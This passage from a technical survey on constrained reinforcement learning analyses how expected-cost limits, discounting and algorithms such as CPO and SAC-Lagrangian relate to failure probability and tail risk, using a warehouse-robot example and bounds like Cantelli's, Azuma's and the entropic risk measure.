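The Safety Gym results don't fit the theorem that Chen and colleagues use to explain them. The theorem implies that a policy that meets the tightened limit should be safer than necessary and earn less reward as a result. The learners with a cumulative limit did earn less, but they were also less safe than the ones that limited the probability. In Lunar Lander, a policy that met the tightened limit would have been safe in at least 95% of episodes. The baseline was safe in 89%, so it was either trained to a looser limit or failed to meet its limit. The Safety Gym comparison also uses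 different learning algorithms, and the safety of the cumulative-cost learner had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points in one task and 30 in the other. These results are better evidence that the new gradient works than they are of which limit is better.

Their navigation task, with five obstacles and episodes of 20 steps, gives a cleaner comparison. They trained policies with a range of fixed penalties, either on unsafe steps or on unsafe episodes, and tested each policy on 500 episodes. At the same share of safe episodes, the policies penalized for unsafe episodes generally earned more reward, as expected from the theorem.

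### What discounting does to the bound

All of this assumes $\gamma = 1$, whereas most expected-cost limits use a discount. Let $\tau$ be the step at which the robot first fails, with $\tau = \infty$ if it never does. With the failure flag in the state, the discounted cost of an episode is $\gamma^\tau$, and its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] .$$

If the run continues after each step with probability $\gamma$, this number is the probability that the robot fails before the run randomly stops. A cap of 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%, but only over a run of random length, which averages 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

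The designer usually cares about a fixed horizon, such as a shift. If a failure happens by step $T$, its discounted cost is at least $\gamma^T$, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\tau \le T) \;\le\; d\,\gamma^{-T} .$$

The bound also holds without the flag, because the discounted count of unsafe steps is at least $\gamma^\tau$. The factor $\gamma^{-T}$ loosens the bound only slightly if all the danger comes early. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is about 1.1 after 10 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

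The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, since a policy that fails only at step $T$ attains it. The warehouse robot's original cap of $d = 1$ on $C$ limits the probability of a fall at step 0 to 1%. But the cap also allows a policy under which the robot works without incident until step 459 and then, in every episode, falls and blocks the aisle for good. The discounted cost is $0.99^{459} \times 100 = 0.99$, which is below the cap. A certain fall at any later step also satisfies the cap. Even a constraint that keeps $C$ at or below 1 almost surely would allow these policies.

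Failures that are spread evenly over time are less extreme but more typical of real machines. Let the robot fail with probability $h$ at each step, given that it has not failed yet. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, h\,(1-h)^t = \frac{h}{1-\gamma(1-h)} .$$

For $h = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted cost is 0.09, but the robot fails within 1,000 steps with probability 0.63, and this probability approaches 1 as the robot keeps running. If the designer lowers the cap to 0.01, the highest constant risk that satisfies it is about 0.0001 per step. At that risk, the robot fails within 1,000 steps with probability 0.096, almost ten times the 0.01 that someone might take the cap to guarantee.

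A discount factor closer to 1 helps a lot. The table uses the same risk of 0.001 per step and adds the cap that would guarantee, for any policy, a failure probability of at most 1% over 1,000 steps.

| $\gamma$ | Discounted cost at a risk of 0.001 per step | Factor $\gamma^{-1000}$ | Cap needed for 1% over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 23,000 | 0.0000004 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 0.0037 |
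| 0.9999 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.0090 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the random stop comes after 10,000 steps on average, so the discounted cost of 0.91 is above the 1,000-step failure probability of 0.63. The discounted cost can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk over a given shift. It never exceeds the probability of failing at some point in an unlimited run, but capping it does not limit that probability. For any $\gamma$ below 1 and any positive cap, a robot that is certain to fail still meets the cap if it fails late enough.

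Paternain and colleagues prove a discounted guarantee of this kind for a horizon that the designer chooses. To keep the failure probability at or below $\varepsilon$ up to step $T$, the discounted expected number of unsafe steps must be at most $\varepsilon\gamma^T$. The safe window can be arbitrarily long, as they say, but this limit shrinks exponentially with the window's length. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about two millionths of a step. To ensure that some policy can meet it, the theorem assumes that there is a policy whose probability of ever being unsafe is about two in a hundred million.

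### A cost design for discounted training

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies for real robots under a limit on expected discounted cost and derive what that limit implies about the failure probability. The cost is $1 - \varepsilon/(T+1)$ in an unsafe state and $-\varepsilon/(T+1)$ in a safe one, and its expected discounted sum must be at most 0. Subtracting $\varepsilon/(T+1)$ at every step builds the cap into the cost, so with $\gamma = 1$ the requirement is again that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\varepsilon$.

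With $\gamma < 1$, the requirement becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t \text{ is unsafe}\}\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t .$$

Multiplying both sides by $\gamma^{-T}$ turns the left side into something at least as large as the undiscounted count, and the union bound then gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure by step } T) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\kappa , \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k} .$$

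The factor $\kappa$ is the average of $\gamma^{-k}$ over the episode. It equals 1 when $\gamma = 1$, and the excess failure probability $\varepsilon(\kappa - 1)$ is at most $\varepsilon T(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma^T)$. For a fixed episode length, this excess therefore shrinks to zero in proportion to $1-\gamma$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Over 1,000 steps with a target of 5%, the failure probability is guaranteed to be at most 5.3% at $\gamma = 0.9999$ and 8.6% at $\gamma = 0.999$.

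The experiments, however, use $\gamma = 0.99$. For a humanoid robot with episodes of 500 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound on the failure probability is about 3. For a small drone with episodes of 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it is about 115. Both bounds exceed 1, so neither limits the failure probability. With the cost as defined above, a drone could come too close to an obstacle for one step in every ten-second flight and still satisfy the limit, as long as this happened after the first 5.3 seconds. Mestres and colleagues show that dividing the allowance $\varepsilon/(T+1)$ by $\kappa$ restores the exact guarantee. For the drone, this would make the allowance about 2,300 times smaller.

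Mestres and colleagues made this choice for practical reasons. Their theory also covers the failure probability itself, as a cost that depends on the whole episode, but learning tended to stall when they used it. They suspect the signal was too sparse, since each episode yields a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues did train successfully on that signal, but in simulated tasks that are simpler than controlling a humanoid. Mestres and colleagues also found that a discount below 1 worked better when combined with a smoothed cost, which rises before any failure, as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set.

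Their training method starts from the update that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, would make to the policy. If that update appears to keep the expected cost within the limit, the method uses it. Otherwise it uses the closest update that does. The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, and the drone, a Crazyflie, learned to fly to changing targets among moving obstacles. In simulation, these policies broke the safety limits much less often than policies trained with PPO alone, and they earned comparable reward in the walking and drone tasks. In the squatting task, PPO with a safety penalty did about as well once the penalty had the right weight, but the right weight varied from task to task.

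Mestres and colleagues then ran the policies on the physical robots without further training. They report that the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena, but they give failure rates only for the simulations. They acknowledge that the experiments don't meet some of the theory's assumptions and that the guarantees are loose compared with the observed safety. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the evidence that these robots are safe comes from the test runs, because a policy could meet the limit and still fail in every episode.

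## Do policies optimised under an expected-cost limit take on tail risk?

A cap on mean cost allows policies with very heavy cost tails, but a learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest reward, which need not have a heavy tail. It will have one if rare, large costs yield more reward per unit of mean cost than small, routine costs do. In experiments, many policies trained under such a cap do have heavy tails, though in the clearest cases the tail brought no extra reward.

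### An optimum that gambles

Suppose the warehouse robot picks one of three plans at the start of each shift. It can keep to the wide aisles, for a reward of 0 and no cost. It can take the narrow aisle, as under the steady policy, for a reward of 0.4 and a guaranteed cost of 1. Or it can take a steeper ramp than before, for a reward of 1, where it falls with probability 0.02 at a cost of 100, so the mean cost is 2. The cap on expected cost is again $d = 1$.

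The robot would exceed the cap if it took the ramp in every shift. But the cap applies to the overall mean, so the robot can take the ramp in a random half of its shifts and keep to the wide aisles in the others.

| Policy | Reward | Mean of $C$ | CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide aisles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow aisle | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp in every shift | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Ramp in half of the shifts | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |

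The policy in the last row earns the most reward possible under the cap. The ramp yields a reward of 0.5 per unit of mean cost and the narrow aisle only 0.4, so any shift in the narrow aisle uses up allowance that would yield more reward on the ramp. The optimal policy has a cost of 100 in 1% of shifts and 0 in the rest, as the gambling policy does, so it also has the highest CVaR that the cap allows.

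Under a limit of 1 on the CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best policy is instead to take the narrow aisle in every shift. The reward is 0.4, a fifth less than under the expected-cost limit. If the robot otherwise kept to the wide aisles, it could take the ramp in only one shift in 40, for an average reward of 0.025. If it took the narrow aisle in all other shifts, any use of the ramp would break the limit.

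### Why the optimum randomizes

In larger problems, the linear program over the discounted visit frequencies $x(s,a)$ finds the optimum. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability that the episode starts in state $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a')$ the probability of moving to $s$ after action $a'$ in state $s'$. The program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\;\; & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s, \\
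& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d .
\end{aligned}
$$

The equations match the visits to each state with the arrivals there, and the last line caps the expected cost. *Linear programming formulation*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the same program with a cost to minimize instead of a reward. To turn a solution into a policy, the designer divides each $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in that state.

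If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. At a corner, the number of non-zero frequencies is at most the number of constraints, not counting $x \ge 0$. There is one constraint for each state and one for each cap. Every state the robot visits needs at least one non-zero frequency, for the action the robot takes there. With a single cap, this leaves at most one extra non-zero frequency, so the robot needs to randomize in one state at most, between two actions. With $K$ caps, it needs to randomize in $K$ states at most.

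Altman covers the number of randomizations in the discounted-cost chapter of his book. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with countably many states, some optimal policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a non-randomized policy. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run average costs, some optimal policy randomizes in at most $K$ states.

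Using a Lagrange multiplier leads to the same optimum. With a multiplier of $\lambda = 0.5$ per unit of mean cost, the ramp is worth $1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$, the same as the wide aisles, while the narrow aisle is worth $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. The ramp is the best plan below this multiplier, and the wide aisles are best above it. The narrow aisle is never best, because the multiplier would have to be below 0.4 for it to beat the wide aisles and above 0.6 for it to beat the ramp. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier therefore switches between always taking the ramp and always taking the wide aisles.

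A ban on random choice would make the narrow aisle optimal here, since always taking the ramp would exceed the cap. The ban would not keep the robot off the original ramp, which has a fall probability of 0.01, because the robot could take that ramp every shift and still meet the cap.

### When the gamble loses

The robot would take the narrow aisle in every shift if that aisle's reward were above 0.5, if the probability of a fall on the ramp were above 0.025, or if the designer set the cost of lying in the main aisle above 1.25 per step. In each case, the narrow aisle would give more reward per unit of mean cost than the ramp. If both routes gave the same reward per unit of mean cost, the cap would give no reason to prefer the one with the thinner tail.

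A looser cap can make the optimal policy take the risky ramp again. Suppose that the narrow aisle gives a reward of 0.6 and the cap is 1.5. A robot that takes the narrow aisle in every shift leaves a third of the cap unused. It can use the rest only by taking the ramp in some shifts instead, which adds 0.4 to the reward and 1 to the mean cost of each. The optimal policy takes the ramp in half of the shifts, so the robot again falls in 1% of all shifts. The choice of route thus depends on the extra reward for each extra unit of mean cost.

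The gamble is also not worthwhile if a policy with little or no cost already earns close to the highest possible reward, because accepting more cost can then add little reward.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, point out that a learner under a mean limit prefers the policy with the higher return, even if its cost varies more. This holds whether the mean is over shifts or, as in language-model training, over prompts. Their example shows that an optimum can also exceed the cap often but only slightly. An episode has two steps, and at each one the agent either moves, which adds 1 to both reward and cost, or stays, which adds nothing. The cap is 1.95. They describe a policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step. Its mean cost is only 1.8, but its total cost is 2 in 81% of episodes. Under a cap on the mean cost of the whole episode, the agent can move with probability 0.975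 at each step, and its total cost then exceeds 1.95 in 95% of episodes.

### Policies that the linear program cannot tell apart

Two policies with the same visit frequencies have the same expected reward and cost, but the tails of their cost distributions can be very different. Suppose brushing a shelf costs 1, and the robot does so independently with probability 0.01 at each step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its cost return has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, and it exceeds 10 in fewer than one episode in a billion.

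Now suppose the robot randomizes only once, at the start of the shift. With probability 0.01 it brushes a shelf at every step, and otherwise it never does. The visit frequencies are the same as before, but the cost is 100 in 1% of shifts.

A policy taken from the linear program's solution makes a new random choice each time it visits a state where it randomizes. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* notes that such a policy may randomize infinitely often over time. The paper also describes optimal policies for which the number of caps limits the amount of randomization in any one run. Limiting randomization can increase tail risk, because if a run contains only one random choice, there are no others to average out its effect.

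### What CPO and PPO-Lagrangian control

When the state space is large or the transition probabilities are unknown, the linear program is impractical, so researchers train neural-network policies instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, which improves a policy in small steps. At each step, CPO uses episodes from the current policy to estimate how a change would affect the mean reward and the mean cost. It then looks for the change that raises the reward most while keeping the estimated mean cost within the cap and the new policy close to the old one. *TRC* (2023) states this subproblem using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to measure closeness. CPO solves the subproblem with a linear approximation to the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation to the divergence.

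CPO's safety guarantee is an upper bound on the next policy's expected cost, and this bound can be well above the cap. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that the permitted excess grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, unless the steps shrink to match. The bound also leaves out the error from estimating costs with a limited number of episodes. CPO approximates an update that has a firmer guarantee but whose steps would be too small to be practical.

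PPO-Lagrangian applies PPO to the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, raising $\lambda$ when the measured mean cost is above the cap and lowering it when the mean is below. SAC-Lagrangian does the same with SAC, a learning algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the adjustment depends only on the gap between the mean and the cap, so two policies with the same mean but different tails have the same effect on $\lambda$. They add that with neural networks, the method does not guarantee that even the mean will meet the cap. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) notes that Lagrangian methods bring the expected cost within the cap only asymptotically, and give little assurance that the policies used during training will meet it.

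Firmer results exist for finite problems with a simulator. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, analyze an algorithm that alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraint penalties and adjusting those penalties. With enough samples, the resulting policy meets every limit exactly with probability at least $1-4\delta$, or up to a small tolerance with probability at least $1-3\delta$. These limits again apply to expected values, and the failure probability comes from the random samples used to find the policy, so it does not bound the chance of a high-cost episode.

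The algorithm returns a *mixture policy*, which means that the operator runs one of the policies found along the way, chosen at random. The mixture meets the cap only on average over this draw. In the three-plan example, about half of the policies always take the ramp, so an operator who draws one and keeps it has about an even chance of getting a robot that takes the ramp in every shift, at a mean cost of 2.

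### Heavy tails in trained policies

Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal near a hazardous area, with a cost of 1 for every step inside the area. The cap on an episode's total cost was 15. They trained each learner three times and ran 100 test episodes per trained policy. Their own method, WCSAC, limits an estimate of the CVaR instead of the mean.

| Learner | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth | Return |
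|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, $\varepsilon = 0.9$ | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the cap with a mean cost of 14.3. With that mean, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most 143, and they averaged 141.8, so nearly all of the cost fell in that tenth. Compared with SAC without a limit, the mean was a third lower, but the average of the worst tenth was two and a half times as high.

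The robot did not gain reward from this tail. WCSAC with $\varepsilon = 0.9$ had a higher return, a lower mean cost and a much lighter tail, so SAC-Lagrangian did not find the best policy under its own limit. The figures also combine three trained policies, and one bad training run could account for all 30 of the worst episodes. Yang and colleagues describe how the robot can get stuck in the hazard early in training, and a policy that still did this occasionally would produce such a tail. The robot's paths better support the idea that learners use the cost their limit allows. Yang and colleagues report that the final CPO and SAC-Lagrangian policies still took risks within the limit for a larger return.

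CPO follows the same pattern in the newer experiments by Tetteh and Fleming. Its policy met the cap on average but not in the tail, and its return was only 2.9. Three other learners had returns of about 25 on the same task, but their mean costs were around 50, twice the cap, and their worst-tenth averages were between 110 and 134. On a task where the robot pushes a box, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of about zero, with a mean cost of 8 and a worst-tenth average of 76, three times the cap.

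A limit on mean cost is probably not the only cause of these tails. Tetteh and Fleming also tried four kinds of stronger or tail-aware constraint on the first of these tasks. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth average stayed above about 130. Either the learners failed to find a good policy with a light tail, or the task hardly allows one.

### Mild tails

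In the same study, SAC-Lagrangian had much lighter tails on two of the four running tasks, in which simulated legged robots had to stay below a speed limit. Each step above the limit had a cost of 1, and the cap was again 25. On Ant, a four-legged runner, the mean cost was 2.9 and the worst-tenth average was 6.1. On Walker2d, a two-legged runner, they were 1.6 and 6.8. SAC-Lagrangian also had a higher return on Ant than OQ-SAC, the tail-aware method that Tetteh and Fleming tested (2,909 against 2,656).

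The low mean partly explains this. The bound $d/\varepsilon$ implies that any policy with a mean of 2.5 or less has a worst-tenth average of at most 25. The Walker2d policies meet this condition on average, and the Ant policies nearly do.

On the other two running tasks, SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the cap even on average. Its mean cost was 308 on HalfCheetah, another two-legged runner, and 70 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with worst-tenth averages of 597 and 97. When Tetteh and Fleming trained it with lower caps, 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, it kept the worst-tenth average within 25 on both tasks, in one training run each. PPO-Lagrangian kept that average within 25 on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized the mean instead of the CVaR had worst-tenth averages of 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Hopper, over three runs each.

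On every running task, at least one method kept the worst-tenth average within 25, but none did so on any navigation task. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to how often an episode can be both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every test episode on HalfCheetah and earned a high return, but it stayed within budget in only 7% of episodes on a task that requires pressing buttons among hazards. This fits the condition under which the gamble loses, since a runner can earn a high reward without speeding. But some other difference between running and navigation could be responsible.

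However, navigation doesn't always produce a wide spread of costs. In He, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, RCPO, a Lagrangian method that limits the mean, had the lowest average cost, at 1.17 with a reported spread of 1.46. SAC-Lagrangian averaged 3.52 with a spread of 6.42, and WCSAC, despite its CVaR limit, averaged 1.79 with a spread of 4.29.

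In these tests, each step too close to an obstacle costs 1, and a collision ends the episode. A crash stops the cost from rising further, so a narrow spread of costs is weak evidence that crashes are rare. RCPO collided in 4.0% of episodes and the CVaR-limited method that He and colleagues propose in 1.7%, although the latter's average cost was higher, at 1.52. Both collision rates have a reported spread of almost five percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

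## Which additional assumptions give stronger tail bounds?

Without further assumptions, a policy with a mean cost of 1 can have a CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ anywhere between 1 and 20. If the variance of the cost return is also known, it gives a bound on the violation probability that falls with the square of the threshold. If no single step can change the expected total by much, the bound falls exponentially. Neither assumption improves on Markov's inequality for the gambling policy at $\ell = 100$, because all of that policy's risk comes from one permanent failure.

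### A known variance

Let $\mu$ be the mean of $C$ and $\sigma^2$ its variance. For any threshold $\ell$ above $\mu$, *Cantelli's inequality* gives

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2} .$$

The proof applies Markov's inequality to a square. Let $x = \ell - \mu$ and $u \ge 0$. Every episode with $C \ge \ell$ has $(C-\mu+u)^2 \ge (x+u)^2$, and the mean of the left side is $\sigma^2 + u^2$. The probability that $C \ge \ell$ is therefore at most $(\sigma^2+u^2)/(x+u)^2$, which is smallest at $u = \sigma^2/x$. The inequality also holds when credits can make $C$ negative, because a square is never negative.

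With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\ell = 21$, the bound is 0.0099, while Markov's inequality gives 0.048. Far above the mean, making the distance from the mean ten times as large makes the bound about a hundred times smaller. If the designer knows only upper limits on the mean and the variance, the inequality still holds with those limits in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, as long as $\ell$ is above the limit on the mean.

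A policy that costs 21 in 0.99% of episodes and 0.8 in the rest has this mean and variance and attains the bound. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* cites the general result that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter.

Cantelli's inequality removes the heavy penalty on routine costs. To keep the probability of a cost of 10 or more at 0.001, the rule $d = \varepsilon\ell$ allowed a mean of only 0.01. By Cantelli's inequality, a mean of 1 is acceptable if the standard deviation is at most 0.28. The steady policy has a standard deviation of 0, so it passes. The variance also limits the CVaR:

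$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \;\le\; \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} .$$

For $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 9.7 instead of 20.

The gambling policy has a variance of 99, the largest possible for a return between 0 and 100 with mean 1. At $\ell = 100$, Cantelli's and Markov's inequalities both give 0.01, the true probability. At $\ell = 10$, Cantelli's gives 0.55, which is worse than Markov's 0.1. For non-negative costs, Cantelli's inequality is tighter than Markov's only when $\sigma^2 < \mu(\ell-\mu)$.

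### Computing the variance

The variance of $C$ does not split into one term per state and action, but it obeys a recursion of its own, which Sobel published in 1982. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards under the policy, and $W(s)$ the variance of that cost. If $c$ is the cost of the next step and $s'$ the state that follows, then

$$W(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big(c + \gamma V(s') \,\big|\, s\big) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[W(s') \,\big|\, s\big] .$$

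The first term is the uncertainty that the next step resolves, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) derives the equation from the law of total variance. The factor is $\gamma^2$ because scaling a quantity by $\gamma$ scales its variance by $\gamma^2$.

Once $V$ is known, this is a set of linear equations with one unknown per state. *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) gives the solution in matrix form for costs that depend only on the state. When $V$ is also unknown, the equations are not linear because the first term contains squares of $V$. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) keeps the equations linear by solving for the mean and the mean square together, then subtracts the squared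 mean from the mean square to get the variance.

The robot that brushes a shelf independently with probability 0.01 at each step, at a cost of 1, always has the same expected future cost. The only uncertainty at each step is therefore whether it brushes a shelf, which has a variance of 0.0099. The recursion gives $W = 0.0099/(1-0.99^2) = 0.50$. The policy that decides at random once, at the start, whether to brush a shelf at every step has the same visit frequencies, but its total discounted cost has a variance of 99.

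Minimizing the variance is harder than computing it. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) points out that the recursion lacks monotonicity, so a choice that lowers the variance from one state onwards can raise it from the start. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to aisle A, where it always incurs a cost of 10, or to aisle B, where it has two options. One costs nothing, and the other costs 8 or 12 with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, the free option has zero variance within aisle B, but the overall variance is 25 because the total cost is either 0 or 10. With the other option, the overall variance is only 2. A limit on variance alone could therefore push the robot towards the more costly option, because variance also penalizes costs below the mean.

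### Limited surprise at each step

Imagine an observer who updates a forecast of the shift's total cost after every step. The forecast is the cost paid so far plus the discounted expected cost to come:

$$M_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t V(s_t) .$$

It starts at the mean, $V(s_0)$, and ends at $C$. Its expected change at each step is zero, because $V$ already includes everything the observer can expect. A process with this property is a *martingale*.

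Suppose that step $t$ can never change the forecast by more than $\gamma^t b$. *Azuma's inequality* then gives, for any excess $x$ over the mean,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(C \ge V(s_0) + x\big) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2(1-\gamma^2)}{2b^2}\Big) .$$

The proof uses $e^{\theta(C - V(s_0))}$ for some $\theta > 0$, which turns the sum of the changes into a product. A change with mean zero and size at most $\gamma^t b$ multiplies the expected product by at most $\exp(\theta^2\gamma^{2t}b^2/2)$. Multiplying these factors over all steps bounds the expectation by $\exp\big(\theta^2 b^2/(2(1-\gamma^2))\big)$. Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential and choosing the best $\theta$ gives the result.

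With $b = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $x = 30$, the bound is about 0.00013. For a policy with a mean of 1, Markov's inequality gives 0.032 at the same threshold of 31.

Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a two-sided version for the discounted reward of deterministic policies in finite MDPs, which also applies to costs. Their bound depends on $K$, the largest possible gap between the value of the next state and the value expected one step earlier. If $K = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem guarantees that $C$ is within 23 of its mean in at least 99% of episodes.

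The mean in this inequality is the mean cost from the state where the episode starts. For shifts that begin at the crowded loading dock, where the mean cost is 50, the inequality limits only the excess over 50. To get a bound around the overall mean of about 1, the designer has to count the random start as one more step, which can raise the forecast by 49.

Azuma's inequality can also be very loose, since it allows for a change of size $b$ at every step. The robot that brushes shelves at random has surprises of nearly 1, but only at one step in a hundred. For a cost of 10 or more, Azuma's inequality gives 0.45 and Cantelli's gives 0.006. *Freedman's inequality* combines the two kinds of information. If the variances of the individual changes add up to at most $v$ in every episode, the bound is

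$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2(v + bx/3)}\Big) ,$$

which is about 0.00001 for this robot.

### Why irreversible failures defeat the bound

When the gambling robot falls, the forecast jumps from 1 to 100, so $b = 99$, and the formula bounds the probability of a cost of 100 by 0.99. The formula allows for a jump of similar size at every later step, though nothing uncertain happens after the first. Counting only the first jump lowers the bound to $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61, which is still far above the true probability of 0.01. The bound would be the same even if the robot fell once in a million shifts, because Azuma's inequality uses the size of a jump and ignores its probability. Freedman's inequality uses both, but lowers the bound only to 0.23.

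The size of the jump depends on how long the damage lasts. If staff take 10 steps on average to return a fallen robot to its route, a fall adds at most about 10 to the expected cost. Sayedana and colleagues make a similar connection for undiscounted long-run rewards. Under an optimal policy, the surprise is at most the largest reward per step times the *diameter*, which is the expected number of steps to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the robot cannot leave some state, the diameter is infinite.

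Even a jump of 10 is too large for a useful bound at $\gamma = 0.99$, where the bound is 0.38 for the largest possible excess. A longer horizon helps when accidents are temporary, because they can average out, but the effect of a permanent accident grows with the horizon. With the same jump at $\gamma = 0.9999$, the largest return is 10,000 and the bound for an excess of 3,000 is 0.00012, about the same as for an excess of 30 out of 100 when $b = 1$.

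A designer who wants an exponential bound should first identify the failures the robot cannot recover from. Their probability needs a separate limit, such as the one the failure flag provides. Azuma's or Freedman's inequality can then bound the accumulated cost of the recoverable failures.

### Exponential moments and entropic risk

A designer can also assume, or require, a limit on the exponential moment $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$ itself. The usual way to express it is the *entropic risk*

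$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(C) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big] , \qquad \theta > 0 .$$

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) traces this measure to expected utility theory. The measure approaches the mean as $\theta$ goes to 0 and the largest possible cost as $\theta$ grows. It is 1 at every $\theta$ for the steady policy, while for the gambling policy it is 1.7 at $\theta = 0.01$ and 54 at $\theta = 0.1$. A limit with a small $\theta$ therefore hardly distinguishes the two policies.

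If the entropic risk is at most $m$, Markov's inequality for $e^{\theta C}$ gives the *Chernoff bound*

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \;\le\; e^{-\theta(\ell - m)} .$$

With $\theta = 0.1$ and $m = 2$, the probability of a cost of 50 or more is at most 0.008, and the probability of a cost of 100 or more is at most 0.00006. The bound falls by a factor of ten for every additional 23 units of cost. If the robot otherwise incurs no cost, this limit allows it to take the ramp in about one shift in a thousand.

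The choice of $\theta$ depends on the unit of cost. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* notes that entropic risk, unlike CVaR, is not *coherent*, meaning that it lacks some standard properties of a risk measure. For example, a coherent risk measure doubles when every cost doubles, but the entropic risk of the gambling policy at $\theta = 0.01$ grows by a factor of 3.6.

Entropic risk is popular mainly because it is easy to compute step by step. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) credits the recursion to Howard and Matheson (1972). *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) calls it the only risk measure that allows such a decomposition. The mean does too, as the limit at $\theta = 0$, and other measures become computable once the state includes the cost so far. For a discounted return the recursion is

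$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(C \mid s) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(\theta c + \theta\gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\theta\gamma}(C' \mid s')\big)\,\Big|\, s\Big] ,$$

where $C'$ is the cost return from the next state. The parameter shrinks from $\theta$ to $\theta\gamma$ at each step, so the best policy becomes less cautious as the episode goes on. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) illustrates this with a repeated choice between two gambles. The optimal policy picks the one with the lower mean reward the first time and the other one ever after. In finite problems, as Jaquette proved in 1976, the optimal policy eventually stops changing.

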